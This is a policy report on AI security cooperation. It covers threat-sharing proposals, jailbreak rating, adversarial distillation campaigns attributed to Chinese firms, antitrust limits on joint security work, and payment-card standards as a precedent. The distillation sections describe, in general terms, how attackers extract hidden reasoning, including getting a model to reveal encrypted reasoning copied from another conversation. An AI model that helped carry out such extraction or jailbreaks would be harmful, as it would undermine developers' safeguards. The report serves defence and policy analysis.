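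Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports in SAFE, the Open Secure AI Alliance's proposed exchange, because nobody publishes anything when an agent tests a boundary and fails to get through (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). He adds that such failures often have no patch and no recognisable signature, so the usual ways of reporting software flaws don't suit them.

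### Proposals for an AI sharing centre

The American government proposed a dedicated centre for sharing threat information, the AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan gave the job jointly to the White House's cyber office, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, described the centre as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date. There is no public sign that it has opened since.

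Some of the people who would have to work with a new centre doubt that it is necessary. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre, argued for using existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Meserole told Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building institutions from scratch. IT-ISAC and Meserole's organisation both run such channels, so they have an interest in whether a new centre is built. They are probably right about ordinary break-ins, since a flaw in a remote-access product is the same whether the victim is a bank or an AI developer. Existing centres are less prepared to handle reports of a jailbreak or a dangerous new ability, because their members may be unable to fix the problem and the details could do harm if they leaked.

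The existing channels also don't bring several developers and the government into the same conversation. In the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Meserole describes one channel between individual developers and government agencies and another among the Forum's members. An agency could combine reports from each company, but only if every company told it about the same attack.

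Developers have asked for better ways to share threat information. An April 2026 OpenAI plan calls for a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others could share threat information and coordinate urgent countermeasures, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants to connect to the channels the government already uses. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told lawmakers that companies need quick and sensitive channels to the government and to each other, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*.

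A dispute in June 2026 showed what can go wrong without such channels. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June. Anthropic objected that the cause was a narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman blames the lack of standard procedures and shared facts, and proposes an "AI threat fusion center" to bring government and industry together. Her strongest argument is that companies can't see the classified intelligence about who might misuse their models, a problem an industry body can't solve alone.

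The Forum has since addressed a smaller part of the problem, disagreement over how serious a jailbreak is. Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of what they find. The rating scale the Forum proposed in November could help with such disputes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the scale also takes into account how easy a jailbreak is to discover. The Forum is still testing whether different people give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. A reliable scale would let A tell B how serious a jailbreak was before handing over the prompt. The proposed scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, so it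 wouldn't help to rate an attempted theft.

The government hasn't settled who would run a new centre. In August 2026, a report recommended giving AI the same official status as sectors like energy, with CISA as its lead agency (covered in Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). But CISA wasn't part of the White House's AI task force that autumn, and experts said its absence could make it harder to work with operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, 2026, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*). These organisations are potential victims of attackers who use AI, so their needs differ from those of a developer whose weights someone has tried to steal.

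## What did cooperation against distillation achieve?

The response to adversarial distillation is the best-documented case of frontier developers cooperating against a foreign threat. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on campaigns they attributed to Chinese companies, and both shared information with competitors. This sharing helped Anthropic identify who was behind some of the campaigns, but there is no public evidence that Chinese companies extracted less because of it.

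### How a model's answers carry its abilities

To improve its own model (the student) at mathematics, a distiller sends thousands of problems to a stronger model (the teacher) and saves the worked solutions. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to produce those solutions itself. If this goes well, the student also gets better at similar problems outside the collection. The distiller never sees the teacher's weights, and the student can have a different size and design. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, the result depends partly on how many outputs the distiller can collect and how much computing power it has for training.

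Worked reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so developers usually hide their models' full reasoning and show customers a summary. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI tested how much the full reasoning helps by training copies of the same student on different data. The copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than the one trained on summaries and final answers.

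The Forum's brief describes several ways that distillers try to recover a teacher model's hidden reasoning. They may ask the model to explain its steps on hard problems, correct a draft chain of reasoning, or grade another model's answers and explain the grades. But educators, programmers and researchers make the same requests every day, and the Forum acknowledges that every method on its list also has harmless uses. Distillation itself is often legitimate too, since frontier developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

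Distillation differs from ordinary use mainly in the pattern across many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a typical prompt, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but Anthropic saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Each account may send very few prompts. In a campaign against OpenAI in July 2026, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days, an average of four each. A per-account limit low enough to stop them would also have stopped most ordinary customers.

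### Why it helps to compare notes

A distiller who spreads a campaign over several developers leaves each with weaker evidence. Suppose 100,000 groups of linked accounts each use three developers' models, and 100 of these groups belong to distillers. Each developer's alarm goes off for 80 per cent of the distillers' groups and 4 per cent of the ordinary ones.

| Where the alarm goes off | Distillers' groups | Ordinary groups | Share belonging to distillers |
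|---|---|---|---|
| At developer A | 80 | 3,996 | 2% |
| At both A and B | 64 | 160 | 29% |
| At A, B and C | 51 | 6 | 89% |

If developer A banned every group that set off its own alarm, 98 per cent of the banned groups would be innocent. If all three developers compared alarms and banned only the groups that set off all three, about nine in ten bans would be correct. They would miss almost half of the distillers, but could investigate the groups that set off two alarms.

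The calculation assumes that false alarms at different developers are unrelated. This is too optimistic, because a research firm that sends the same test questions to all three models could set off every alarm. The developers also need a shared clue, such as a payment card or a network address, to know that they are looking at the same group. Like other indicators of compromise, these clues reveal little about the company that shares them.

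Anthropic seems to have benefited from this kind of comparison. It identified the companies behind the campaigns from network addresses, account data and other technical traces. In some cases, industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Sharing information would also make it safer to follow some of the American government's advice. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommended subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that they learn less from them. If A did this based only on its own alarm, nearly all of the altered answers would go to ordinary customers. Unlike customers who are wrongly banned, who can at least complain, they may never find out that their answers were made slightly worse.

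### From Anthropic's disclosure to the government's advisory

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through services that resell it. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

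Other developers made similar complaints that month. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that Google found a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests against its Gemini model. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security, an online journal on national security law.

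The Forum published its brief on the same day as Anthropic's disclosure. The brief explains distillers' methods and the abilities they look for, such as coding and scientific reasoning, and warns that a student model can acquire these abilities without the teacher's safety training. But it gives no figures, names no suspects and recommends no particular defences. It is a useful introduction for outsiders, while Anthropic's post is much closer to a warning that another developer could act on.

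The cooperation became public on 6 April, when Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. The Star's version of the story, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), adds that OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Anthropic, Google and the Forum declined to comment. The sharing had probably begun earlier, since Anthropic wrote in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that, according to Bloomberg, uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting the sharing.

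On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, to the heads of government departments. He wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He promised that the government would tell American AI companies about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate with each other, and work with them on best practices. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable, but announced no sanctions. A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to identify distillers publicly and allow the president to sanction them.

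The September advisory went further than the memorandum by naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The three agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also listed warning signs, such as new accounts that immediately use as much as their subscription allows. They marked the advisory clear under the Traffic Light Protocol, so even companies outside the Forum could use it.

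On 30 September, OpenAI described the July campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The attackers had copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and manipulated the model into revealing it in another. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity started on 1 July and had grown to 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this.

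OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same weakness and that it had shared information about the incident with the Forum. This is the clearest public example of a warning that competitors could use, because each could test its own model for the weakness. It isn't clear whether the competitors heard in July, while the campaign was running, or two months later.

### Did the campaigns shrink?

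The July campaign took place about three months after the press reported on the companies' cooperation, so sharing hadn't stopped distillation by then. It might still have made distillation slower or more expensive. To judge this, outsiders would need figures for how much the distillers extracted before and after the sharing began, and nobody has published them.

The later figures in OpenAI's November report, *Combatting adversarial distillation*, don't show what cooperation achieved. The company was banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to 凤凰网, and the rate had risen sharply in the summer. That could mean OpenAI had become better at detecting distillers, there were more of them, or the same distillers kept opening new accounts. Anthropic found that the resellers replaced accounts when it banned them.

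OpenAI's other figure is more encouraging. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But these figures come from OpenAI's internal tests, in which other AI models played the attackers. Real distillers may try methods that OpenAI didn't test, and they can still train on the answers that every customer sees. The result also concerns only one company's own models, so it doesn't show that cooperation caused the improvement.

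A better measure of cooperation would be how many campaigns a developer found because of another developer's tip, and how much sooner it found them. The price of resold access would also be informative. If bans and shared indicators were hurting resellers, the resellers would probably have to charge more to cover the cost of replacing accounts. Developers could track these prices without revealing anything about their defences.

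### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The three agencies called distillation the "core" of the six companies' development strategy, and Anthropic wrote that rapid advances by the companies it accused depended "in significant part" on American models. Kratsios was more cautious about the results, saying that models built through distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", according to Asia Times.

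The Chinese government rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning responded on 9 September, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry used those words for the advisory's claims. The commerce ministry gave a longer reply the same day. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment on OpenAI's accusation but reported no reply.

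The ministry is right that distillation is common, but the American complaint is about distillation without permission. Chinese developers often publish their models under licences that allow distillation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit competitors from distilling theirs. In Xinhua's account of its reply, the ministry doesn't address any of the specific campaigns.

The advisory has weaknesses of its own. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that period, in August and September 2025. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI had published that model's weights under a permissive licence, so distilling it would count as authorised under the Forum's definition. These problems are a reason for caution about the claim that distillation was the core of anyone's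 strategy, but they don't undermine the evidence that large campaigns took place.

The number of exchanges shows that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but not how good their models would have been without it. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, which only its developer could do. Distillation probably also helped some companies more than others, since Anthropic attributed nearly 90 times as many exchanges to MiniMax as to DeepSeek. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, from Just Security, supports tough measures against the distillers but accepts that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer.

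The dispute matters for policy because it affects how well restrictions on chip exports appear to work. If Chinese companies are catching up mainly through their own research, the restrictions may look ineffective. Anthropic argues that distillation makes the restrictions look less effective than they are, and that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Anthropic has long supported the restrictions, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the Chinese government has an interest in the opposite one.

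### Why weight theft is a harder case

Companies that cooperate against distillation may not cooperate against weight theft. Distillation directly threatens their revenue. According to an anonymous source in The Star's report, American officials estimated that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. A state that stole weights for a few intelligence operations might do much more harm to the public while taking hardly any customers from the developer.

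Distillation is also easier to detect than theft of model weights. A developer can study a distiller's requests for weeks, but it may not discover a theft, or have anything to share about it, until long afterwards. A late warning is also less useful against theft. A distiller gains a little from each answer, so a warning halfway through a campaign can still limit the loss, but one issued after a thief has copied the weights can only help other developers.

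Pooling evidence may also help less against theft than against distillation. Distillers have good reason to collect answers from several developers' models, since each has different strengths, and this leaves overlapping traces that developers can usefully compare. A thief needs to succeed only once, so other developers might have seen nothing that could have helped the first victim, though they would still benefit from a warning if the thief tried the same method on them.

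Finally, distillation is much less embarrassing to discuss than weight theft. A developer can present thousands of imitators as proof of its model's quality, and Anthropic and OpenAI both used their disclosures to argue for policies they wanted. They could describe fake accounts and suspicious prompts without explaining how they store their weights or who can read them. A developer that reported a theft would face questions about both, and might have to admit that it had ignored good advice.

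Some of the groundwork carries over to protecting model weights. The companies now have a contract, regular contacts and some experience of acting on each other's warnings. A more relevant test of cooperation on weight security would be whether a developer that found an intruder near its weights would warn its competitors within hours, before it knew how the intruder got in. None of the Forum's members has publicly described doing this.

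## Does antitrust law stop developers from agreeing on security practices?

For the most part, it doesn't. American antitrust law allows competing developers to warn each other about attacks and to publish voluntary security advice. It becomes an obstacle when they promise each other to follow the advice, and a serious one when they agree to hold back a model from release. But a company's lawyers have to guess how a judge would see a project, and their caution can delay work that is legal.

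### The rule on agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, or "per se", because they almost always harm customers. Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or jointly cut their output can't defend themselves by arguing that no harm resulted. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs harms against benefits. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then point to benefits such as a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits.

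The rule covers only agreements. A developer that decides alone to adopt SL4 security, or to delay a model for a year, doesn't break it.

A safety rationale may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because companies can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers could still argue that a security agreement improves their product, since customers want a model that nobody has tampered with. But the main benefit of stopping a state from stealing model weights goes to the public, and a court might refuse to count it.

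Customers who lose money because of an unlawful agreement can sue for three times their loss, and each company that took part can be liable for the whole sum. Even a small chance of losing such a lawsuit is therefore expensive for a company.

### Four kinds of cooperation

| Conduct | Likely treatment in an American court | What would add to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging attack indicators | Lawful in nearly all cases | Including prices, release dates or research plans |
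| Publishing recommended controls | Lawful if companies can ignore them | Favouring one member's product |
| Agreeing to require those controls | Rule of reason | Refusing to deal with companies that don't comply |
| Agreeing not to train or release a model until the controls are in place | Rule of reason at best, unlawful per se at worst | A long or open-ended delay |

Sharing attack indicators carries little antitrust risk because they contain no information about how companies compete. In the earlier hypothetical warning, developer A replaced "an unreleased model" with "stored model weights" to protect a secret. That edit also removes the only part that would raise an antitrust concern, since a competitor that knows what A is about to release might release its own model more slowly.

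Published advice can lead to antitrust liability if companies use it to shut out a rival. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code, and the Supreme Court later refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A recommendation to cap outgoing data would be hard to challenge on these grounds, but a recommendation to use a particular chip would be easier to challenge if it came from a consortium member that sells the chip.

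Requiring the controls is riskier because companies give up their freedom to choose. But a consortium would need to require them to solve the dilemma of companies A and B, which would each save money by secretly breaking a security pledge. The most delicate issue is how the group treats outsiders. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer complained that gas utilities refused to supply gas for its burner because the burner lacked the industry association's seal of approval. The Supreme Court allowed the suit to go ahead. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, are also the largest American cloud providers. If they agreed not to rent chips to any developer without certain controls, a start-up that couldn't afford the controls could make a similar complaint.

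An agreement to hold back a model carries the most antitrust risk because it directly limits what the companies produce. In Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane warn that a coordinated limit on releases could resemble an output restraint and so be a per se violation. They want Congress to permit such agreements, which gives them some reason to stress the risk, but their reading of the law is reasonable.

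Strict security slows research, so a plaintiff could argue that an agreement to adopt SL4 is really an agreement to slow down. The companies would have a stronger defense than if they had agreed to pause, because the delay would be a side effect of protecting the weights. A court would probably judge the agreement under the rule of reason.

### The protection that already exists

In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, said that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", partly because technical details of attacks are very different from prices or business plans. Lawyers had been advising companies not to exchange threat warnings with competitors. However, the agencies' statement doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. It also drew on general guidelines for collaboration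 between competitors, which the agencies withdrew in December 2024 and have not replaced.

Congress gave firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, private companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help each other deal with a threat, for cybersecurity purposes. The definition of an indicator includes the way an attacker got past a security control, so a warning about a break-in aimed at model weights should qualify. Schnabel and Crane point out that the act does not cover newer AI risks. Someone who distills a model through paid accounts does not fit neatly under the act, and a model that has learned to help with biological weapons is not a cyber threat to its developer.

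The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since relied on short extensions, one of which ran until 30 September 2026. In June, Roll Call reported that political objections to CISA, the cybersecurity agency with the same initials, had helped delay a long-term renewal. A House draft would extend the act through the 2035 financial year. It is unclear whether Congress has acted since September, so a developer would need to check that the act is in force before relying on it. Information that companies shared while it was in force stays protected.

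A 2004 law gives more limited help to standards organisations. If an organisation notifies the agencies of its work, plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss instead of triple that amount, and courts must judge its standards work under the rule of reason. To qualify, it has to be open to interested parties, balance their interests and offer a way to appeal. CoSAI's host, OASIS, is much closer to this model than the Forum, which admits only frontier developers. But the law doesn't cover the companies taking part, so it wouldn't protect Google or Anthropic if they agreed to enforce a standard.

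### The Schiff–Banks bill

The main proposal for new protection is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The first of its two antitrust exemptions would let companies exchange information and assistance about certain AI security risks. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI to reduce those risks, provided they first notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing.

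The bill's list of risks starts with theft or distillation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by organisations they control, in a way that seriously threatens national security. It also covers help with weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and dangerous self-improvement. The last item is vulnerability to unauthorised access, explicitly including the copying of weights, if that access would benefit one of the four countries or create a substantial risk of the other listed harms. Theft by ordinary criminals might therefore fall outside the bill unless they took a dangerous model.

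Companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. Anyone who received information would need internal controls to limit its use for anything else. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop cooperation that was likely to increase the risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version in June, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have required companies to notify the FTC as well, and either agency could have ended the immunity by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. The July bill drops the FTC's role, which makes the exemption more dependable for companies and removes a check on them.

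Neither version clearly covers an agreement to require security controls. For example, a promise among the Forum's members to cap outgoing data and accept inspections would go beyond exchanging information or assistance, and it wouldn't obviously delay or limit AI. The members could try to bring it under the second exemption by agreeing not to train models above a certain size without the cap. The bill would then protect a promise to stop training more clearly than a promise to protect the weights, even though the bill is about security.

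The bill has made little visible progress. Policy Soup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) shows that the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors for the House version. Senators also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year, before further negotiations. There is no public sign that either route has produced a law.

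### The case for an exemption

Schnabel and Crane argue that uncertainty about antitrust law is the main obstacle. An engineer who finds a flaw that affects other companies' models may need to call a counterpart the same day, but the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to give blanket approval for such calls. Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan, or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Both often take months. Another law protects joint research ventures that notify the government, but it suits formal contracts better than urgent calls.

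Their best evidence is Meserole's testimony to Congress. He said that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it". The distinction between identifying distillation and countering it makes legal sense. If three developers compare evidence and each decides alone which accounts to ban, they are sharing information. If they agree to ban the same accounts, they are jointly refusing to serve a customer, which looks like a boycott. The bill might not solve this problem easily, because its exemption for sharing information doesn't permit boycotts. Joint bans would probably need both the exemption for agreements that limit the use of AI and advance notice to the government.

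It is hard to tell how much of the caution comes from antitrust concerns. Schnabel and Crane accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also keep developers apart. They disclose that they helped develop an earlier version of the proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which supports the bill. The members Meserole represents would also benefit from an exemption. OpenAI later told the Forum about the July distillation campaign and the weakness behind it, so the law hasn't prevented all useful warnings.

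### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

The argument over exemptions changed on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for developers to coordinate on slowing AI progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Amodei suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one to start work.

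Six days after the essay, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, alleges one violation of section 1 and asks for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement. Price-fixing cases usually depend on uncovering a secret deal, but *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that this complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives has met regularly since July, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

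The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so slower improvement at the same price is an overcharge. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and an agreement makes the service worth 5 per cent less than it would have been. Each subscriber loses $1 a month, which comes to $120 million a year across all subscribers, or $360 million after damages are tripled.

The complaint concedes that the alleged agreement has not yet affected the products on sale, which will make damages hard to prove. The plaintiffs also have to show that the executives committed their companies to something rather than just endorsing the same idea on social media. But if the plaintiffs can prove an agreement to slow down, the companies' safety motives may not be much of a defense, for the same reason the engineers lost in 1978.

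The plaintiffs' theory doesn't fit ordinary security cooperation well, because telling Google the address of a server that attacked OpenAI doesn't make any subscriber's chatbot worse. The plaintiffs also don't object to a company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. But their theory could apply to an agreement on expensive security controls if those controls delayed improvements.

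As of 3 October, none of the four defendants had responded to the complaint. Their responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December. The court hasn't certified the class of subscribers that the plaintiffs want to represent.

### Is the request for an exemption a pretext?

After Amodei's essay, critics increasingly saw an antitrust exemption as permission to slow down together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions. By October,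 the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Suspicion of a broad antitrust exemption is reasonable because the largest developers could use a joint pause to protect their lead, or set security requirements that only they could afford. There is much less reason to object to sharing threat information, which gives a company few ways to raise prices or exclude a rival. The Schiff–Banks bill covers both, so opposition to coordinated slowdowns may also be holding up the less controversial provisions on information sharing.

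Other lawyers think existing law is good enough. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection and oversight. This view has some historical support. In 2000, the Justice Department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats. This shows such plans can be legal, but it doesn't address Schnabel and Crane's complaint about how long approval takes. The two views are compatible if companies seek approval for a standing arrangement rather than for each warning.

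Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) in November opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber had asked the experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would think of a narrow exemption for threat sharing.

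### European competition law

The European Union draws a similar line. Article 101 of its main treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but makes an exception for those that promote technical progress, provided that customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions go no further than necessary, and real competition remains. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a technical standard normally causes no problem if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, access is on fair terms, and compliance is voluntary. CoSAI's papers would fit this description better than a compulsory rule written by six developers.

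In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler, which avoided a fine by reporting it. The three carmakers had cooperated legitimately on technology for cleaning diesel exhaust, but then agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. A consortium should therefore treat any common security level as a minimum. An agreement among its members not to exceed that level, perhaps to save money, would raise a similar antitrust problem.

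### Which security work the law plausibly deters

Antitrust law is a poor explanation for the lack of public guidance on protecting model weights. The Frontier Model Forum could publish a graded set of security controls, including a cap on outgoing data, and let each member decide which ones to adopt. Members can also warn each other about break-ins with little legal risk, particularly while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force.

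The law is more likely to discourage informal calls between engineers, joint bans on distillers, and detailed exchanges about what unreleased models can do. In these cases, clear guidance from the agencies might help almost as much as a new statute, although it wouldn't stop private lawsuits. The law most strongly deters joint limits on training or release and compulsory controls backed by penalties.

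Developers that want compulsory controls can find out, without waiting for Congress, whether antitrust law is an obstacle. They could draft a specific set that leaves out release dates and research plans, then ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. A refusal would be much better evidence of a legal obstacle than the general concerns they have described so far.

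## How did industry-written security standards become binding in payments and electricity?

Shops that take payment cards and companies that run the American power grid must follow detailed security standards that their industries first wrote themselves. The card networks made their standard binding through contracts, without a law. The electricity industry relied on voluntary rules for more than three decades, until Congress made them compulsory two years after a blackout that affected about 50 million people. In both cases, somebody gained the power to punish companies that ignored the rules, a power that none of the three AI consortia has.

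### How five card networks came to share a standard

In the early 2000s, when thieves copied card numbers from a shop's computers and used them elsewhere, much of the loss fell on the banks that had issued the cards, so the shop had too little reason to pay for good security. A frontier developer is in a similar position if most of the harm from the theft of its weights falls on other people.

In 1999 Visa announced a security programme for businesses that handled its customers' card data, and it put the programme into use in 2001, according to the payment processor Worldpay. MasterCard, American Express and Discover set up their own programmes. A shop that accepted several kinds of card then had to satisfy several sets of rules, which was a heavy burden, according to O'Reilly's *PCI DSS*, a guide to the standard that replaced these programmes.

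Visa and MasterCard agreed on the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004. They created it by aligning their existing programmes, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS)?* (2012). The Frontier Model Forum also started from existing practice when it wrote its 2024 brief. But the Forum's members were describing their own security, whereas the card networks were mainly writing rules for merchants, banks and payment processors, and strict rules are much easier to agree on when someone else has to pay for them.

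On 7 September 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain the standard and approve the companies that check compliance. Merchants and banks could comment on drafts and elect a board of advisers, but the card networks kept control of enforcement. The Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) states that each network "will remain responsible for its own compliance programs". Visa's *Security Standards* confirms that Visa continued to manage its own enforcement after the Council took over the standard.

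This arrangement probably also reduces the antitrust risk, because the five competing networks share a text but each decides separately whom to punish.

PCI DSS has 12 requirements, such as installing a firewall and replacing default passwords. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in several American industries, points out that the standard can be very detailed because merchants and processors all handle much the same data. A company that can't meet a requirement as written may use a different safeguard if it shows that the safeguard achieves the same objective.

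### How the contracts work

A shop's contract is usually with a bank that collects its card payments, called the acquiring bank, and not with Visa or MasterCard. The networks therefore enforce the standard through the banks:

1. The network's rules make the acquiring bank responsible for its merchants' compliance.
2. The bank requires compliance in its contract with the merchant, which also has to repay any penalty that the bank incurs because of it.
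3. If the merchant doesn't comply, the network fines the bank, and the bank collects the money from the merchant.
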